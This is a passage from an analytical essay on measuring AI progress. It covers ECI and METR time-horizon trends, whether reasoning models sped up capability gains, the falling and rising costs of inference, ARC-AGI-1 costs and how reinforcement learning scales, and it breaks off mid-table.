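On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. By 9 June 2026, the date of the last record in the data, the reasoning line had reached 162.0. The non-reasoning line, extended to the same day, would have reached 143.7. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of this 18-point difference, and the reasoning line's steeper slope accounts for the rest. At the non-reasoning line's rate, gaining those 18 points would have taken nearly three years.

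The estimated rate before the acceleration depends on where the data begin. In an earlier analysis that went back to December 2021, Epoch AI found 8.3 points a year before the acceleration and 15.5 after it. The second rate was 1.85 times the first, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

Time horizons show a larger change, at least in the most recent estimates. The doubling times in *METR Time Horizons* amount to growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. The estimates depend heavily on the starting date. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year, and 131 days for models since 2023, or about sevenfold. Using METR's original measurements, Epoch AI had found a much smaller change, an acceleration of 40% starting in October 2024.

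### The same model with and without reasoning

The trend lines compare models that differ in size, data and developer. A cleaner comparison is between two versions of the same model, one trained to reason and one not. The scores below come from Epoch AI's September data. The last two columns convert each gain into months of progress at the old and new rates.

| Non-reasoning version | Reasoning version | Gain | Months at 6.4 points a year | Months at 14.2 points a year |
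|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2, 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

DeepSeek's pair is especially useful because the two models share a base and appeared within a month of each other. R1's lead equaled more than a year of progress at the old rate but less than six months at the new one. The two Qwen models came out on the same day in July 2025, and the gap between them was nearly as large. In both cases the 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap. The Kimi comparison is weaker because the developer had four months between releases to make other improvements.

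The Gemini pair gained only one point, although the intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be larger. Reasoning training evidently didn't guarantee a big jump. The gains could also pass to models that answer directly. Two months after R1, DeepSeek released an updated V3 that scored 137.1, closing 4 points of the 6.6-point gap.

The jump was much smaller on METR's tasks. In the original measurements, which Epoch AI reproduces, V3 had a horizon of 18.5 minutes and R1 had a horizon of 26.9 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, that gain equals less than four months of progress. The intervals for the two horizons also overlap heavily. R1 did far better than V3 on mathematics exams, but METR's tasks require a model to use tools and recover from errors over many actions, and the earliest reasoning models had little training in that.

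These pairs support the jump better than the steeper slope. If reasoning training fully explained the slope, the gap between paired versions should have grown over time. The two trend lines were about 7 points apart when R1 came out and would have been about 11 apart by the time of the Qwen pair, yet the gap between the Qwen models was slightly smaller than DeepSeek's. This suggests that much of the later progress came from improvements that both versions shared, such as better base models and data. But two pairs from different companies can't settle this, and the non-reasoning versions may have improved by learning from reasoning models' output.

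### Whether reasoning models were the cause

The timing of the acceleration counts against the claim that reasoning models caused it. Epoch AI's best estimate of when the ECI trend sped up is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. The entire 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also falls before that release.

The method partly explains the early date. It required the two lines to meet at the bend, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. Suppose progress had followed the later trend lines exactly, rising 6.4 points a year until September 2024, then jumping 4.7 points and continuing at 14.2 points a year. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the other in early February 2024, about seven months before the jump. Requiring the lines to meet will therefore tend to place the bend too early.

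The models' own scores are harder to explain away. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an ECI score of 126.2. Claude 3 Opus, the next model on the non-reasoning frontier, came nearly a year later and has a score of only 126.5. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 134.3, a rise of 7.8 points in under eight months, or about 12 points a year. GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. Over the twelve months from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, non-reasoning models gained 11.1 points, not far below the 14.2 points a year gained in the reasoning era.

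The old rate of 6.4 points a year therefore averages a flat year and a fast one. GPT-4's score has an interval from 121 to 130, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. But if non-reasoning models could have kept improving at 11 points a year, reasoning models increased the rate by only about a quarter, instead of more than doubling it.

METR's original measurements follow a similar pattern. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and Claude 3 Opus was only slightly better at 6.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes in June 2024, before any reasoning model was on the market. Its October version reached 29.6 minutes, ahead of o1-preview's 22.2. The confidence intervals are wide, but the first big improvement on these tasks came from a model not sold as a reasoning model.

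There is also evidence that reasoning models helped cause the speed-up. In the April study, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted scores better than a single line that could bend at any date. Reasoning models also scored clearly higher during the months when companies were releasing both kinds. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and its non-reasoning model GPT-4.5 scored 5 points lower when it came out two months later.

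Even so, the term "reasoning models" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers spent more compute on each answer, did more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI points out that comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of these changes. The paired comparisons can't either, because the reasoning version usually has both the extra training and the longer chain of thought.

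The comparison has also weakened over time because the leading developers stopped building non-reasoning flagship models. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including some that don't write a long chain of thought, such as the updated DeepSeek-V3. The non-reasoning line is therefore based on only ten record-setting models and is extrapolated after February 2025. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025 without a thinking mode, scored nearly 3 points above the extrapolated line but more than 8 points below the reasoning line.

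The evidence for a jump of around 5 or 6 ECI points from the combined change is stronger than the evidence for any particular slope. Reasoning models have probably helped keep progress fast since 2024, but they don't explain why it sped up in the spring of that year.

### Problems with the measures

The three measures that showed an acceleration mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers during training. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may have been smaller in work without such checks. The indexes can't show progress on tasks they don't contain, whether or not the underlying skills carry over to those tasks.

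In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR acknowledges much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which isn't true of most paid work. In earlier research, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. It also found exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

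Some of these errors would change the length of the horizon without changing how fast it grows. If METR's testers took five times as long as an experienced employee on every task, a ten-hour horizon would really be two hours, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is quite possible, since familiarity with a project may matter more for longer tasks.

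Records of real work give shorter horizons. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. Naam estimates that models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Projections from the ECI to METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the OpenAI horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than these projections implied. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and tasks were timed differently from METR's. But the slower growth is a more serious objection than the shorter horizons, because a constant error in the human times wouldn't cause it.

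The ECI has no natural unit. A model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130, and we can't easily verify that going from 120 to 130 is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. The formula that converts benchmark scores into capability makes those steps equal by assumption. A different formula could keep every model in the same order but stretch one part of the scale, which would change the slopes.

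Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14.2 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase. The same progress is therefore linear in ECI points and exponential in time horizons, and which measure is correct depends on what use of AI we want to measure. Both show a change in rate, but a change in the tests could also cause that. If newer benchmarks separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, and the formula doesn't fully allow for this, the trend can bend upwards without real progress getting any faster.

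Mathematics and programming benchmarks such as FrontierMath appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. METR's suite also combines short, simple tasks with long ones, and models moved from the short tasks to the long ones during this period. Agreement between these measures is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between independent tests would be. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with the same tasks throughout, showed no acceleration, which is what we would expect if changes in the tasks caused the apparent acceleration elsewhere. The like-for-like gains of DeepSeek and Qwen are less affected by this problem because the two models in each pair came out at nearly the same time.

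### What happened in 2026

The faster rate held into 2026. The ECI record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates are calculated from only the first and last scores in each period, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. But they show no sign of compounding, or of the slowdown that Josh You had thought possible for 2026.

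Time horizons can't show whether progress sped up, because METR's tests are now too easy for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or just a statistical artefact.

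To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) later described even this larger suite as nearly saturated. Suppose that 20 tasks take people about 16 hours each, and that a model's odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the length doubles. If the model solves 11 of the 20, its horizon is about 20 hours. If it solves three more, its horizon is about 43 hours, more than twice as long.

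Choices in the analysis also matter more for models with long time horizons. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A measurement above that limit shows that a model is very good at the kind of task in the suite, but isn't precise enough to show whether the doubling time has changed.

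Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the alarming figure for Mythos was for 50% success, that the chart showed plenty of room for improvement at higher success rates, and that the model wasn't far from the existing ECI trend. According to Naam, Mythos's time horizon at 80% success was only about four hours. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written that spring, also thought it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up, because Mythos was one data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have produced it.

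The strongest evidence for a further acceleration comes from inside one company. METR investigated Anthropic with access to internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main estimate, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised it. Most of that earlier period was already part of the reasoning era, so this would be a second acceleration.

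Much of the case for a speedup depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Without the newest internal models, the estimate was about 1.7. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

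Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and by 22.4 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic was 3 points behind OpenAI at the start of the second period and about 1 point ahead at the end, so roughly 4 of the 15.6 points it gained in that period came from catching up and overtaking. A company can speed up in this way while the best score across all companies keeps rising at the same rate.

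Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that instead attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations because, at Anthropic's request, METR left out most of the evidence it found most informative.

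## How much of the gain comes from longer thinking, and whether its cost lasts

Much of the early reasoning models' advantage came from writing far more tokens per answer, which raises the cost of every answer. Toby Ord attributes between 63% and 92% of one model's gains on three benchmarks to longer chains of thought. The same performance soon became cheaper, though estimates of how fast range from less than twofold to thirteenfold a year. But running the best available models has become more expensive.

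### The gain measured in training compute

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how many times more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. This factor, called the compute-equivalent gain, expresses an improvement in method as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect.

Ho and Berg took a family of models from one developer and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its pre-training compute. They then found the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. The gain is

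gain = C(s) / C₀,

where s is the reasoning model's score, C(s) is the compute at which the curve reaches that score, and C₀ is the compute that went into pre-training its non-reasoning counterpart.

Suppose a non-reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50%, and each tenfold increase in training compute triples the odds of a right answer. Non-reasoning models would then score 75% at 10²⁶ FLOP and 90% at 10²⁷. If the reasoning version of the original model scores 75%, its gain is equivalent to using 10 times as much training compute. If it scores 90%, the gain is equivalent to using 100 times as much. A 15-point difference in score therefore changes the estimated gain tenfold, which is one reason such estimates are uncertain.

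For o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Ho and Berg found gains of the same order on mock versions of the AIME and on MATH level 5, that collection's hardest problems. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their central estimate was about 10, with results ranging from 1 to 100. The gains on these benchmarks were plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer design. The OpenAI reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

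The method is known to understate the gain. Later models in a family are better partly because developers improved their pre-training methods, but the curve attributes the whole improvement to compute, so it underestimates how much compute would be needed to match the reasoning model's score. The Claude estimate also depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Anthropic described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5, but hasn't said exactly what it changed.

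Ho and Berg also averaged the scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had both. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, but rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. The benchmarks that barely improved included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, which tests creative fiction.

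Fiction is hard to grade automatically, so it gives developers a poor training signal. GeoBench may depend more on how well a model handles images. But neither explanation fits every case, since reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also uses images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which requires original answers to open-ended questions. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with definite answers, so the proportion of ordinary work with no gain could easily be higher than 10%.

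Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg used it to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. They treated the gain without extended thinking as the effect of training, then divided the gain with extended thinking by it to get the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were roughly equal. Because they multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means that each contributes a little over threefold.

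### Comparing answers of the same length

Ho and Berg pointed out that some of the gain they had credited to training came from longer answers. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through problems at greater length than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing two to three times as many tokens.

In October 2025, Ord used the same data to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. He extended the line down to the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used to estimate what the newer model would have scored with answers of that length. Its lead over the older model at that length is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer chains.

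| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Further gain from longer chains, in points | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH level 5 required chains up to 30 times as long, so each doubling added roughly 6 points. The first doubling might take an answer from 500 tokens to 1,000, and the fifth from 8,000 to 16,000.

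The 92% share from longer chains on the mock AIME is probably too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to zero on this exam, and a score can't fall below zero, so the true curve must flatten as the number of tokens shrinks. A straight line keeps falling, so it predicts too low a score for the newer model with short answers and makes the gain from training look too small. If a curve predicted a score 4 points higher, for example, the gain from training would be 8 points instead of 4, and the share from longer chains would drop to 84%. Ord tried S-shaped curves and still found that longer chains contributed much more than training.

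He had only one pair of models and made the same assumption about them as Ho and Berg did. If Anthropic had also improved the underlying model in other ways, the equal-length gain would include those improvements, so reasoning training would have contributed even less.

However, Ord's percentages are better read as the share of the improvement that a user gets only by paying for more tokens. They don't show how much of the improvement would have happened without reasoning training. He first measured the effect of training at a fixed length, and then the effect of lengthening the trained model's chains. If he had lengthened the chains first, he would have attributed little of the improvement to length and most of it to training, because untrained models gained little when users asked them to think for longer. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to make good use of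 a long chain.

### Costs paid once and costs paid at every use

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every answer the model gives. Suppose a round of reasoning training costs $10 million and the model then answers a billion questions. The training adds one cent to the cost of each answer, or a tenth of a cent if the model answers ten billion. If longer thinking costs two cents per answer, that cost stays the same at ten billion answers, and the total spent on longer thinking rises from $20 million to $200 million.

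At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prices, a 500-token answer costs less than a cent, and a 15,000-token answer costs about 22 cents. A student with one hard problem can easily afford the longer answer, but a company that needs one for each of a million documents would pay more than $200,000.

At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply, but running models was already a large expense. According to Ord, major AI companies were starting to use more compute to serve customers than to train models, so a tenfold increase in the cost of an answer would directly affect their finances.

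If scores rise by equal amounts each time the number of thinking tokens doubles, users can buy several quick improvements before the next one costs more than they will pay, so scores make a one-time jump. Longer thinking can contribute to a lasting increase in the rate of progress only if the cost of a given amount of useful thinking keeps falling.

### Whether agents' work is becoming more expensive

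METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks a model can complete, but not the cost of completing them. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether part of the growth in time horizons came from higher spending. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time the task takes a human. If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $10 on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $5, even if the agent finishes in ten minutes.

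To answer the question, Ord used a METR chart showing how several models' time horizons grew with the amount spent. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that. Each model on the chart had a point at which its hourly cost was lowest. Beyond that point, longer tasks cost more per hour, until additional spending had almost no effect.

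The lowest hourly cost was about 40 cents for Grok 4 and $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Near the models' limits, the cost rose to $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At these limits, the models also failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest and near their limits. Ord considered this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would overstate practical progress, because each new record would require more spending per hour, and useful applications would fall further behind the records.

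Ord listed several weaknesses in his own analysis. The chart covered few models, and he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date. METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from those of o1, and he suspected that this made them look several times too expensive. The highest figures, for o3 and GPT-5, are therefore the least reliable.

Dividing the budget by the time horizon can also overstate the cost per hour, because a model's 50% horizon depends on its successes at longer tasks as well as on those near the horizon. Suppose a typical one-hour task costs $1 to run, a typical four-hour task costs $10, and the model needs some four-hour successes to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours. The budget must then be at least $10 per task, and dividing that by 1.6 hours gives $6.25 an hour. But the short tasks cost only $1 an hour and the long ones $2.50 an hour.

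METR's published data allow a more direct calculation, based on the tokens used in successful runs. By this estimate, recent leading models cost around 3% as much as humans on tasks near the models' time horizon, and that percentage shows no upward trend from model to model. The true percentage could be higher, because models may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap, but this wouldn't necessarily hide a rising trend.

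Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between an agent's bill rising because it takes on larger tasks and rising because it spends more on each unit of work. Suppose an engineer charges $120 an hour and an agent can do a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of the engineer's price. If a later agent does an eight-hour task for $48, the bill is eight times as large but still 5% of the engineer's price. Developers could repeat that step many times without making the agent uncompetitive. If the later agent instead needs $60 for a harder one-hour task, it costs half as much as the engineer, and another tenfold increase would make it five times as expensive as the engineer.

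Ord's argument applies only to the second kind of increase. Both kinds raise the number of tokens per task, so a growing token bill doesn't by itself show that progress is becoming unaffordable.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord with a different objection. It agrees that reasoning training pays off largely through longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But all the models in Ord's cost comparison were among the best available when they came out, so the comparison can't show how quickly the same capability becomes cheaper afterwards. (The essay also questions Ord's low estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning.)

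In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 cost more per token. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate that the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

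Several changes contribute to the fall. Developers use distillation to give small models the abilities of larger ones, and they train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software produces tokens with less computation, and newer chips do each operation for less money.

Suppose a job costs $50,000 when done by the first AI capable of it and $5,000 when done by a person. If the AI's cost falls tenfold a year, it matches the person's after one year. If it falls fivefold a year, this takes about 17 months. A high initial price therefore delays practical use, but if the delay is the same for every capability, it doesn't change the rate of progress. Progress in practical use would be slower than METR's trend only if the delay kept growing, as Ord predicted. For that to happen, the cost of new capabilities would have to keep rising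 relative to human pay.

Epoch AI thought the fall in costs might slow. Very small models may never be good general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle. They also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the trend may overstate how quickly real work becomes cheaper.

### Why price studies disagree

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines historical token prices with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so its cost estimates account for longer chains of thought. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year among models that performed better or cost less than earlier ones. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

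The first of these estimates is very imprecise. Costs fell an estimated 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold for the mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, the interval is so wide that costs may not have fallen at all. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

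Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how quickly scores would have improved if spending had stayed the same. Holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, but lowered it by only about 15% in the mock AIME data. This is surprising because Ord found that longer chains contributed a far larger share of the gain on the mock AIME than on GPQA.

The two results are compatible because Ord compared two models released four months apart, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half. A model may need far more tokens than its predecessor to reach a given score, and a smaller model may then reach the same score for a fraction of the price. This seems to have happened on the AIME, where within months 10 cents bought about the same performance as a dollar had. Longer thinking may have produced most of the initial gain there without a lasting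 increase in cost.

The split for GPQA is less certain than it sounds. It comes from 53 price records for models that offered good value at the time. When Gundlach and colleagues used only the seven models that had set a new record score, controlling for cost did not change the rate. With so few models and costs rising steadily over time, that analysis can hardly separate the effect of spending from the effect of the date.

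*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices. It estimated each model's capability from its results on many benchmarks, then calculated how list prices changed for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. For comparison, a fivefold fall would be 80% and a tenfold fall would be 90%.

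Developers rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale. The prices of the individual models Zhu followed fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the improvement came when developers released a more capable model at about the same price as its predecessors, and half of that improvement came in two months, February and September 2025. His index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. This could mean that costs are now falling more slowly, but the interval for those months runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 32%.

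Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the best value available, while Zhu's main index gives equal weight to every listed model, including many that few people use. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell sevenfold a year with equal weights and more than twentyfold when he gave popular models more weight, though this is a small sample from one marketplace. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the gap, because when he followed only the cheapest model above a set level of capability in his full data, the price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level.

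Prices per token also leave out how many tokens a model uses, which is the main issue with reasoning models. Zhu's data don't establish that the price per completed task fell. However, he had token counts from only one measurement, in July or August 2026, and had to apply each model's count to all the earlier months, so his calculation would miss any change over time in how many tokens the same model used.

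Zhu says his data can't test a much larger estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They took account of different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu had data on only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their study. Epoch AI publicised the thirteenfold figure in September 2026, with a headline claiming that AI was becoming cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

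Estimates of the cost per task are more relevant to Ord's argument than estimates of the cost per token, because users pay for finished tasks. The best per-task estimates suggest that the cost falls at least several-fold a year for users willing to switch to the cheapest adequate model, but a company that stays with one model will see hardly any of that drop.

Spending records suggest that many customers do switch to less advanced models. Fortune (2026), citing data from the corporate payments company Ramp, reports that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. Over roughly the last month of that period, the share of their usage that went to the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45%. Part of the 41% fall in price may therefore reflect a move to less capable models. The price per token also does not measure how many tokens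 the businesses needed for each task.

### The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1

Longer thinking can be extremely expensive, as results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles show. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a pattern in a coloured grid, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests of a preview of o3 at two levels of spending. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same benchmark.

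| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and raised the score by less than 12 points, or 1.6 points per doubling of compute. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The first setting therefore cost about five times as much per puzzle as a person, and the second about 900 times as much.

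These dollar figures are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize revised them to match o1-pro's price, then again to match o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. When the results came out, Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* quoted a cost of $6,677 for the lower-compute run on a separate set of 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's table now gives $66,772 for the same run, or about $600 per million tokens, so ARC Prize seems not to have applied the second revision to this entry. At $80 per million, the run would cost about $8,900.

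The cost of reaching a lower level of performance fell sharply within months. By April 2025, o4-mini could solve 21% of the puzzles at about 5 cents per puzzle, according to The Decoder, while o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle for a comparable result. This 220-fold difference exaggerates the general trend because o1-pro was unusually expensive. In the same round of tests, ARC Prize found that o4-mini scored 41% at its medium setting.

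The o3 that OpenAI released that April was a different model from the preview, so comparing their prices doesn't measure how much cheaper the preview's performance had become. The preview had also trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison.

After these tests, ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include its cost. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The higher-compute o3 run cost an estimated $456,000 for 100 puzzles, more than 45 times that limit.

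## Whether more reinforcement learning keeps paying

The charts OpenAI published with o1 suggest that more reinforcement learning keeps improving a reasoning model, but much less efficiently than longer thinking does. By July 2025, at least one developer was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

### Reading OpenAI's charts

The first of OpenAI's two charts plots o1's AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the second plots it against run-time compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. It also said that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pre-training, but didn't explain how.

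In November 2025, Ord compared the slopes of the two plots in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, longer thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute for thinking, or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

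The second figure is rounded up generously. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate the 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much compute. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, which uses another version of the AIME, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points for each. At that rate, 60 points would take about 7,400 times as much compute, which is closer to 10,000. By either estimate, gaining 60 points through training takes far more than the hundredfold increase that is enough with longer thinking.

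Ord also tested the estimate on finished models. If a tenfold increase in training helps half as much as a tenfold increase in tokens per answer, ten times as much training should be worth about three times as many tokens. OpenAI's charts show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This comparison is weaker evidence, because it fits the estimate only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it had. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, better pre-training doesn't explain GPT-5's advantage, but better training problems or methods still could.

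The first chart may overstate how much the training itself helped. R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer during training, and if o1's did too, part of the gain in that chart came from extra run-time compute.

OpenAI (2025) described the results for o3 more favourably, as the same "more compute = better performance" trend it had seen in pre-training. The two accounts are compatible, because a trend can be just as regular but much slower, and Ord guesses that the difference is huge. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Two earlier studies suggest that matching such a step with run-time compute takes about a 1,000-fold increase. Doubling those three factors of ten to six gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This figure is much less reliable than the 10,000-fold one, because one of the two studies was about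 board games and the calculation assumes that the rates hold far beyond the measured range.

### What another tenfold increase costs

Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning was such a small part of it. The table shows how quickly this changes as reinforcement learning grows, with pre-training compute set at 1.

| Reinforcement learning before and after | Total training compute before and after | Total multiplied by |
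|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 1.001 to 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 |

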